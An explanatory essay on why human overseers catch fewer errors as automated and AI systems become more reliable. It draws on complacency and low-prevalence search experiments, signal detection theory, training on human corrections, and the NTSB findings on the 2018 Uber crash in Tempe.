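# How the quality of human intervention changes as AI systems become more reliable

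## Correcting a machine that is usually right

In human oversight of automation, a machine does the work while a person, the overseer, watches for errors. The overseer can intervene by correcting the machine, stopping it or taking over from it. Aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants have relied on this arrangement for decades, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires it for high-risk AI systems.

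A long-standing worry is that people get worse at overseeing a machine as it becomes more reliable. People who seldom see errors tend to miss a larger share of the errors that do occur, or to react to them later. This could create a second problem for AI, because many AI systems also learn from people's corrections.

Tesla's driver-assistance system can steer a car through a city, changing lanes, handling junctions and making turns, while the driver can take over by braking or steering. On its page for owners, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla warns, "Do not become complacent." In medicine, software can listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which the doctor then reads, edits and signs. If the car drives well on nearly every trip and nearly every line of the draft is sound, the driver and the doctor have much the same task of staying ready to correct a rare mistake.

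### Two uses of an intervention

An intervention can prevent immediate harm, as when a driver brakes to avoid a pedestrian or a doctor deletes a wrong dose before the patient receives it. It can also become training data that the developer uses to teach the next version of the system what it should have done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between real-time oversight, which changes a single output before it does damage, and systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system.

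*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers to retrain driving models. The data came from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Whenever a driver or safety tester took control, the car saved the thirty seconds before and after, and the researchers kept 11,162 of these segments. They then tested the retrained models in simulated reconstructions of difficult real scenes. The original model got through 70.87% of the scenes, and a model trained only to copy the recorded driving got through 75.30%, so raw takeovers were useful for training. But drivers may step in too late, or when nothing is wrong. When the researchers also generated earlier versions of the human corrections and replaced doubtful examples with better-scoring alternatives, the figure rose to 81.60%.

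A correction can improve the output and still be bad training data. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 anonymised encounters from a product that drafts medical notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one addition that the model's input does not support. Many of these edits may be right. A doctor may have seen a laboratory result that the software never received, and the patient is better off with it in the note. But a model trained to imitate the edit learns to write down laboratory results that are not in its input. In an experiment with partly synthetic edits, Jeong and colleagues found that training on the raw edits increased unsupported content.

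The absence of an intervention can also become data. Ren and colleagues treat ordinary stretches of automated driving as examples for the model to follow if the driver doesn't take over in the next six seconds. This is sensible if the driver would have objected to anything bad, but if the driver was looking elsewhere, the lack of a takeover is little evidence of how good the driving was.

The two uses also affect each other over time. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn on the job, reports that a robot and its human operator together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, with the operator taking over when the robot failed. Those takeovers both finished the task and improved the robot, and the need for them generally shrank from round to round. This is the goal of such training, but it also changes the overseer's working conditions, since each improvement leaves fewer errors to see.

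### What a good intervention requires

The quality of an intervention depends on whether the overseer notices that something is off, judges that it calls for action, acts in time, and acts well. A driver can see a cyclist but assume that the car has detected the cyclist too, which is a failure of judgement. Another driver can judge correctly but brake a second late, or brake on time but swerve into the next lane.

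In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built small programs with an AI coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks that had one. They did not understand that evidence in five of those tasks, but they recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss therefore came at the first step, producing the evidence, with smaller losses in understanding it and in fixing the defect. The study set no hard deadline of the kind a driver faces, so it cannot show the effect of correcting a defect too late.

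Two rates partly summarise the quality of an overseer's interventions. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors on which the overseer intervenes, and the false correction rate is the share of its correct actions on which the overseer intervenes. Neither is much use alone. For example, an overseer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, makes this argument for scoring both, which it calls the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

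Both rates ignore timing and execution, so a takeover that comes too late still counts as a catch. They are also hard to measure outside a laboratory. Computing the catch rate requires knowing about the errors that nobody caught. The false correction rate depends on which interventions were unnecessary, and this is seldom clear from a log. *DRARL* (2025), a paper on learning from moments when drivers switch the automation off, notes that some drivers do so casually, without any failure by the car.

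### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the worry is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which deals mainly with process plants and takes some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to remove the operator from the system, but still leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator is usually left with two jobs, watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both.

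The first claim is that monitoring suffers. Citing vigilance experiments that go back to 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for much longer than half an hour. Alarms do not solve the problem, because somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve it either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions step by step if the computer was given the job because it weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can. The operator can only judge more loosely whether the result seems acceptable, and Bainbridge thought that even this was impossible in some cases.

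The second claim is that skill fades. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects back and forth. This physical skill decays without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain by acting and seeing the results, decays too. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment, and manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and probably faces an unusual fault as well. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

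*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument, not an experiment, and some of its claims had more evidence than others. Decades of laboratory work supported the half-hour limit, but the warning that later generations of operators would lack the skills of the first was more of a forecast. Researchers later measured skill loss directly and ran controlled tests of complacency, which means checking a system less often than its error rate warrants. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and describes both problems, along with a vicious circle in which people who have lost the skill to take over depend even more on the automation. More recent work applies the original argument to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies it to office workers who now check text instead of producing it, and *AI Agents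 Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to people who supervise software agents.

### A thousand actions

This example uses made-up rates to show what a fall in the catch rate would do. A system takes 1,000 actions, and the overseer wrongly corrects 1% of its correct actions throughout. At first the system has an error rate of 10%, and the overseer catches 80% of the errors. Later the error rate is 1%, and the overseer, who now sees very few errors, catches 30% of them. For comparison, the last column shows an overseer who still catches 80%.

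| Per 1,000 actions | Error rate 10%, catch rate 80% | Error rate 1%, catch rate 30% | Error rate 1%, catch rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 80 | 3 | 8 |
| Errors that escape | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Correct actions wrongly corrected | 9 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Share of corrections that are right | 90% | 23% | 45% |

Escaped errors fall from 20 to 7 even though the oversight is much worse. This is an improvement if only present harm matters, and it comes from the better machine. Even with no oversight, that machine would let 10 errors through, half as many as got past the attentive overseer of the worse machine.

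The corrections also become worse training data. Useful ones drop from 80 to 3 while mistaken ones stay at 9 or 10, so roughly three in four corrections are now mistaken. Inattention is only part of the reason. Even an overseer who still caught 80% of the errors would make more mistaken corrections than useful ones (last column), because there are 990 correct actions to misjudge and only 10 errors to find. Inattention then cuts the useful corrections from 8 to 3 and lets five more errors through.

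An action the overseer leaves alone is more likely to be right in the second case than in the first, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the machine. In the first case, 20 of the 911 uncorrected actions are wrong, or 2.2%. In the second, 7 of about 987 are wrong, or 0.7%. The first overseer reduces the error rate from 10% among all actions to 2.2% among uncorrected ones, while the second reduces it only from 1% to 0.7%.

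A developer who saw only the log of interventions would have trouble telling whether the overseer's attention had slipped. Total corrections fall from 89 to about 13 if it slips and to about 18 if it does not. Both are steep declines, which a better machine also produces.

The worst result in the table, 23%, depends heavily on holding the false correction rate at 1%. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for tasks of this kind, separates two reasons why a catch rate might fall. The overseer may have become worse at telling errors from correct actions, or may simply want more evidence before acting. The ability to tell them apart is called sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the catch rate, F is the false correction rate, and z converts a rate into units of the standard normal distribution. With F fixed at 1%, a fall in H from 80% to 30% lowers d′ from about 3.2 to 1.8, a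 real loss of sensitivity. If d′ instead stayed at 3.2 and the overseer only became more reluctant to step in, a catch rate of 30% would go with a false correction rate of about 0.01%, or roughly one mistaken correction in 9,000 correct actions. The overseer would still catch only 30% of errors, but almost none of the corrections would be wrong.

It is not obvious which of these is more realistic, and the false correction rate could even rise. Vu and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people whose automation far outperformed them felt they were contributing too little. That feeling may lead them to intervene more often than necessary.

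### Rare errors, long sessions and trust

The example changes only the machine's error rate, on the assumption that the catch rate follows. In real situations, the time the overseer has spent watching and the trust built up by past experience usually change too. Bainbridge touches on all three within a few paragraphs. The half-hour limit concerns time on task. The error rate comes up in the remark that operators will not watch a display if the computer is very unlikely to fail, and trust comes up in the remark that they stop monitoring properly after a long period of acceptable operation.

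Rare errors, fatigue and trust built through experience don't always occur together. A driver five minutes into a first trip in a very reliable car faces rare errors, but has had no time to tire and has no history with the car. A doctor in the fourth hour of reading bad drafts is tired, even though errors are common. And a driver whose car has driven without fault for a year may still trust it on the morning after a faulty software update has made it unreliable.

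They usually arrive together, though, because rare errors produce long runs without a mistake. If errors are independent, a system with a 1% error rate has about a 60% chance of completing 50 actions without one. At a 10% error rate, the chance is about 0.5%. One participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described the effect of a clean run: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some of this loss of attention is reasonable. When errors are a tenth as common, each check finds a tenth as many, so a person with other work to do should probably check less. It becomes complacency when the person checks less than the actual error rate warrants.

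The remedy for a falling catch rate depends on its cause. If the cause is long sessions, shorter shifts should help, and a developer could give less weight to corrections made late in a session. If overseers trust the system too much, accurate information about its recent failures might help. But if the rarity of errors itself lowers the catch rate, even a rested and well-informed overseer will miss a larger share of them, and each round of successful training will make the next round's errors harder to catch.

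## Laboratory monitoring of rare failures

In a laboratory, an experimenter can vary a machine's reliability while everyone watches it for the same length of time. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind at the Catholic University of America in the early 1990s. They found that complacency depended on whether the machine's reliability stayed constant, not on how high it was. Other researchers nonetheless often cite the experiments as evidence that people miss failures because a machine is highly reliable.

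### Four gauges and a joystick

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three tasks at once on a simplified flight simulator. Participants always did two of the tasks by hand. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The third task was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges, and a computer did much of this task.

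Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. If the computer detected the fault, it turned on a red light and corrected the gauge within four seconds. If the computer missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

Reliability here meant the share of gauge faults that the computer caught. Participants worked through twelve ten-minute blocks in four half-hour sessions. In the constant condition, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for half of the participants, leaving two for the person. For the other half, it caught nine (56.25%), leaving seven. In the variable condition, the computer switched between these two levels from one block to the next. The experimenters turned the automation off for the last two blocks. They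 had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments, with 40 participants in all, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In one, the two conditions did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the other eleven, people in the variable condition caught significantly more of the faults that the computer missed. The researchers put the onset of this difference at about 20 minutes. The catch rate in the variable condition passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant condition stayed low. When the automation stopped working in block 11, people in the constant condition improved but did not reach the level of those in the variable condition.

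Initial skill and response speed do not explain why the variable group caught more faults, since both groups had detected faults well when they practised without automation, and they responded equally fast. They also did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group did not catch more faults by neglecting those tasks.

Within the constant condition, however, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer left them seven faults per block did about as badly as people whose computer left them two. Parasuraman and colleagues called this somewhat surprising. They explained it with the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a first impression of a device and stop questioning that impression if the device keeps behaving the same way. On this account, people don't form a fixed impression of a computer that alternates between good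 and poor performance every ten minutes.

The experiment found no effect of reliability, but this is weak evidence that reliability doesn't matter. If the subgroups were of equal size, each had only six people. In the 87.5% subgroup, each person had two faults to catch per block, so their catch rate for a block could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it cannot support the claim that rarer failures lower the catch rate, which is the claim that matters most for a system that improves through training.

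### Why competing work matters

In the second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was very efficient whether or not the computer's reliability varied.

The ten-second limit may explain why. If a participant glances at the gauges at regular intervals and always recognises a fault on seeing one, looking at least every ten seconds catches every fault, looking every 20 seconds catches half, and looking every 30 seconds catches a third. The catch rate can therefore fall by two thirds even though the person is awake, sees well and judges correctly. When the person must also make constant small adjustments with a joystick, each glance at the gauges interrupts that task, so someone who believes that the computer is handling the gauges will look at them less often. When the gauges are the only task, the same belief does little harm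 because there is nothing else to look at.

One result from the first experiment does not fit this account well. If people in the variable condition looked at the gauges more often, their joystick performance should have dropped slightly, but it did not. They may have had time to spare, or a ten-minute average may be too coarse to show the effect of a few glances. The 1992 report has no eye-movement data to settle the question.

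Later experiments recorded checking more directly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an automated aid diagnoses faults and the operator can check the diagnosis. Operators must click on a reading to see it, so the researchers could tell which ones each person had consulted. In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not looked at every reading they needed, and the tendency to skip readings was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail.

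But some people make mistakes even with the right reading in front of them. Manzey and colleagues concluded that operators sometimes discount a reading that contradicts the aid, and sometimes look at it without taking it in. They also found that a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, since one visible error may undo some of the trust built up over a long run without errors.

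The lack of competing tasks may also explain why an earlier experiment mostly failed to find complacency. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1989 experiment in which Thackray and Touchstone asked people to watch simulated air traffic for two hours with or without an automated aid. The aid failed once early and once late. People were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second, which is not what growing complacency would produce. Parasuraman's group suggested as reasons that the session was too short and that participants had only one task. The first reason is hard to accept because the group's own effect appeared after about 20 minutes, but the second agrees with their single-task result.

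Prinzel also describes a 1997 replication in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. People still monitored poorly when reliability was constant at 87.5% and well when it varied, so the distance their eyes had to travel was probably not the main obstacle to monitoring. Because the replication left out the 56.25% constant condition, it could not retest whether the level of reliability matters.

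### Decline over a session

The gauge experiments are sometimes grouped with research on the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as a monitoring session goes on. The classic demonstration is Norman Mackworth's clock test, devised in the 1940s. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, although these were no rarer or harder to see. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think sustained watching drains a limited supply of attention, and others think monotony lets the mind wander.

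Neither view can explain the difference between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups. Both groups spent the same two hours at the simulator, and the variable group's catch rate rose during that time. The constant group did poorly from the second block onwards. If tiredness had been the main cause, both groups should have got worse, and more gradually.

### Machines that almost never fail

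A computer that misses one fault in eight is too unreliable to represent an autopilot well. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but did not test this.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested reliability closer to realistic levels. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The studies also tested whether people noticed a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, participants trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. Monitoring was also worse when the displays were harder to interpret, and it declined as people gained experience with the system. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) is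 a dissertation that appears to describe the same research. It adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored worse overall.

These results support the common worry much more directly than the gauge experiments do. Singh, Tiwari and Singh found further support in a flight simulation with 120 non-pilots, five times as many people as in the 1992 experiment. They tested low, moderate and high reliability, and found more complacency when reliability was constantly high. The level of reliability probably does matter, and the early experiment was too small, or its two levels too low, to show it.

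The role of trust is less certain. Bailey and Scerbo varied the machine's reliability, and both trust and monitoring changed with it. Trust may have caused the poorer monitoring, but people could also have checked less because their checks rarely found anything.

Catch rates for very rare failures are hard to measure precisely in experiments. If each participant sees one failure, each contributes a single hit or miss. With 30 participants and a true catch rate of 50%, chance alone can move the measured rate by 18 percentage points in either direction. Giving each participant more failures would make the measurement more precise, but the failures would no longer be so rare.

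*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) used simulated air traffic control with two automated aids. One highlighted aircraft that might be on conflicting paths, and the other resolved the conflicts. The paper reports that people were worse at noticing a failure of the second aid if the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had relied on the highlights to direct their attention. The combination could help as long as the highlights remained reliable. An aid to monitoring is therefore most useful if it doesn't fail in the same situations as the system it helps people monitor.

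### How much the machine does

A separate dispute concerns the degree of automation, meaning how much of the job the machine does. An aid that reroutes two aircraft has a higher degree of automation than one that only highlights them, even if both are equally reliable.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. While the automation worked, performance tended to improve with more of it, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used more automation tended to do worse, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The effect looked strongest in comparisons between machines that only analysed information and machines that also chose what to do.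 The correlation after a breakdown was −0.90 in those comparisons, but that figure seems to rest on only two experiments.

The numbers are rough because the meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, not by how much, and most of the experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the predictions with expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this was not a proper test.

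Whoever is right about the nuclear operators, the correlation of −0.34 concerns how well people take over from a machine that has completely broken down. We can infer little from it about whether an overseer would notice one wrong action among hundreds of right ones.

### Rare targets in pictures

Airport screeners and radiologists search for rare things even without a machine's help. In North American breast cancer screening, for example, there are about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Researchers can therefore study rarity in these tasks without trust in a machine affecting the results.

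People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used an artificial version of baggage screening and reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, so the catch rate, the measure used for overseers, fell from 93% to 70%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that researchers have found similar results when people search for a letter T among Ls.

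The fall can be larger. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets when at most 10% of the images contained one. Training does not remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US Transportation Security Administration officers. Much higher miss rates sometimes appear in this literature, such as 95% for baggage screeners at work, but they do not measure the prevalence effect. Working screeners face hard targets under time pressure, and the figure comes with no comparison to the same screeners searching for common targets.

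According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the images in these experiments stay on the screen until the person decides to move on. In the older vigilance experiments, the signal soon disappeared, so a person could miss it by looking up too late. That can't explain why someone misses a weapon in a still image. The prevalence effect should therefore apply to an overseer who has as much time as needed to read a draft or a proposed change to a program, as well as to one who watches a moving system.

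### Weaker detection or a higher threshold

The false alarm rate helps show whether people who miss rare targets have lost sensitivity or only want more evidence before reporting one. If they have lost sensitivity, they should miss more targets without raising many fewer false alarms. If they have raised their threshold, both hits and false alarms should fall.

Both usually fall. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this as the general finding for baggage images and adds that people also declare an image empty more quickly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, describes the prevalence effect as largely, but not entirely, a shift in the threshold.

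Such a shift can be reasonable. Let *p* be the share of cases that contain a target. To keep expected costs as low as possible, a person should report a target only when

A monitor minimizes expected loss by reporting a target when P(evidence | target) / P(evidence | no target) > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss], where *p* is the prior probability that a target is present.

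If both mistakes are equally bad and half of the cases contain a target, the right-hand side is 1, so the person should report whatever is more likely. If only 1% of the cases contain a target, the right-hand side is 99, and the person needs far stronger evidence to report one. But if a miss is also 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side returns to 1, and the person should require no more evidence for rare targets than for common ones. In cancer screening and airport security, a miss can be far worse than a second look, so the increase in required evidence that would make sense in a game with equal penalties may be much too large there.

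A shift in a person's threshold can be hard to distinguish from a change in their ability to detect targets. The usual measure of that ability, d′, assumes that evidence is equally variable with and without a target. If so, z(H), for the hit rate, rises by 1 whenever z(F), for the false alarm rate, rises by 1 as a person lowers the threshold. For baggage images, z(H) seems to rise by only about 0.6. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* found that d′ fell when working screeners were asked to report threats more readily, but a measure that allowed for the slope of 0.6 did not change significantly. An analyst who relied on d′ would have concluded that the screeners had become worse at detecting threats.

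For rare targets, the same flaw can hide a real loss of detection. In Wolfe's experiment, the hit rate fell from 93% to 70%. If false alarms had fallen from 10% to 1.3% (hypothetical rates, chosen to keep d′ at about 2.8), the standard measure would suggest that people had only raised their threshold. But with a slope of 0.6, raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms to 1.3% would have lowered the hit rate only to about 82%. The further drop to 70% would be a real loss.

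Part of that loss may come from searching less. People have to decide how much evidence they need to call something a target and how long to keep looking. If they give up early, they miss targets they never looked at. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* cites evidence that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. In radiology, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, more than a third of missed cancers are in areas the radiologist never looked at directly. The same paper describes an explanation for this, that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

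A third explanation is habit. Someone who presses the key for "no target" hundreds of times in a row may press it again before taking in the evidence. If so, letting people take back their last answer should help. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* describes one study in which allowing corrections eliminated the prevalence effect, and later ones in which it made only a marginal difference when the search was difficult. Habit thus seems to explain some misses in easy tasks but few in hard ones. For most overseers, the habitual response is even easier than pressing a key, because approving an action often requires doing nothing.

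The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. That change interrupted the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, a method related to the test images that airports plant among real bags. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it worked mainly by lowering the threshold for reporting a target.

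### When a rare category grows

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues asked people to judge whether coloured dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people widened the category and started to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The researchers found the same pattern when people looked for threatening faces and unethical research proposals, and called it prevalence-induced concept change.

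An overseer who behaved like this would still notice errors but, with fewer serious ones to find, would start to correct minor flaws or choices that are merely unusual. This seems more likely where the boundary between an error and an acceptable choice is vague, as with the tone of an email or the smoothness of a lane change, than where it is clear, as with a gauge that is either working or not.

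Feedback seems to influence whether people widen or narrow the category. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones, cites evidence that feedback after every answer can determine the direction of the shift if people don't know beforehand how common the targets are. Plausibly, people learn from feedback that targets are rare and that their doubtful positives are usually wrong. Without it, they can only compare each case with the ones they have just seen. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine the effect of feedback in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

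Overseers often get little feedback of this kind. A driver who brakes usually doesn't find out whether the car would have braked by itself, and someone who rewrites a paragraph seldom learns whether the original was good enough. Overseers may therefore resemble the people in Levari's experiment more than those in Wolfe's.

The value of corrections as training data depends heavily on whether the overseer's threshold for stepping in rises or falls. In the earlier example with 10 errors per 1,000 actions, an overseer who only became more reluctant to step in made almost no mistaken corrections. If the threshold instead falls until the overseer catches 90% of errors, with d′ still at about 3.2, the overseer makes nine useful corrections and about 29 mistaken ones. This prevents more harm than reluctance does, but three quarters of the corrections would teach the system to change something that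 was right.

### Which mechanism each experiment isolates

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Mechanism it points to | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges with and without other tasks (Parasuraman and colleagues) | Constant or variable reliability; competing work | Attention moved elsewhere | Where people looked |
| Mackworth's clock test | Time spent watching | Decline over time | Overload or monotony |
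| Highly reliable displays (Bailey and Scerbo) | Reliability, difficulty and experience | Attention moved elsewhere and decline with experience, not separated | Whether trust was the cause |
| Wolfe's baggage images | Share of images with a target | Threshold raised | How much is due to giving up early |
| Levari's dots, faces and proposals | Share of cases in the category | Threshold lowered | When feedback reverses it |

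## The 2018 Tempe crash and long hours of watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, Vasquez was trained and paid to oversee the car, and an error she missed could kill someone. The evidence is also unusually detailed, because the car recorded what its software detected and a camera recorded where she was looking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analysed both recordings in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

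### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
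| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
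| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also was not designed to handle pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

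A bend in the road might have kept even an attentive driver from noticing Herzberg at first, and the car came out of it 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start reacting, and could have prevented the crash. Participants in the gauge experiments had ten seconds to catch a fault, but in Tempe a single five-second look at the console used up nearly all of the available time.

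### Emergency braking

The Volvo came with a system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians. Uber set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. But in a separate track test with a dummy, the car also either avoided the collision or slowed down significantly.

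Uber's own software could brake, but its designers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It then braked hard only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

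In signal detection terms, Uber set a high threshold for emergency braking and relied on the operator to catch the resulting misses. But the software gave no alert when the one-second wait began, and Vasquez's first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to act on.

### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in 2017, each test car carried two people. According to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), the person in the driver's seat called out cyclists, pedestrians and stop signs, and the person in the passenger seat checked on a laptop that the software had detected them. This gave the driver a reason to keep looking at the road even when the car was driving well.

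Uber moved to one operator per car that autumn, about five months before the crash. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made it easier to record events, and that having one operator per car allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Several operators told Wired that they also found it harder to resist their phones when alone. Two operators Uber had fired for taking photos said they would not have done so with a colleague in the car. They had an interest in blaming the company, but five days before the crash a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division had also urged executives to bring back the second operator.

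Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, more operators had probably broken the rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

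### Complacency and blame

Vasquez looked down towards the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records showed that her personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that it had distracted her. Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another phone.

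The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, but one crash can't establish it. People also use phones in cars they drive themselves, and Vasquez had put her phone in the console before setting off. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the NTSB found no sign of it and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came about 15 minutes after she reached public roads, on the same stretch where she later hit Herzberg.

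The car was also probably not highly reliable. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that it had been performing "as well or better than expected" when Uber removed the second operator. But *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reported from internal documents that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while its competitor Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) also reported that Uber's cars had failed more often than competitors' for over a year.

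Vasquez's test loop was 11.2 miles long, so Uber's target of one intervention every 13 miles implies slightly less than one per loop. Many interventions were probably minor, since the tablet had one button for takeovers in hazardous situations and another for those prompted by odd behaviour. Vasquez had completed the loop more than 70 times, and real emergencies may have been rare enough for the car to seem safe. But a car that needs an intervention every 13 miles warrants nearly constant attention at 45 mph, so her checking was complacent.

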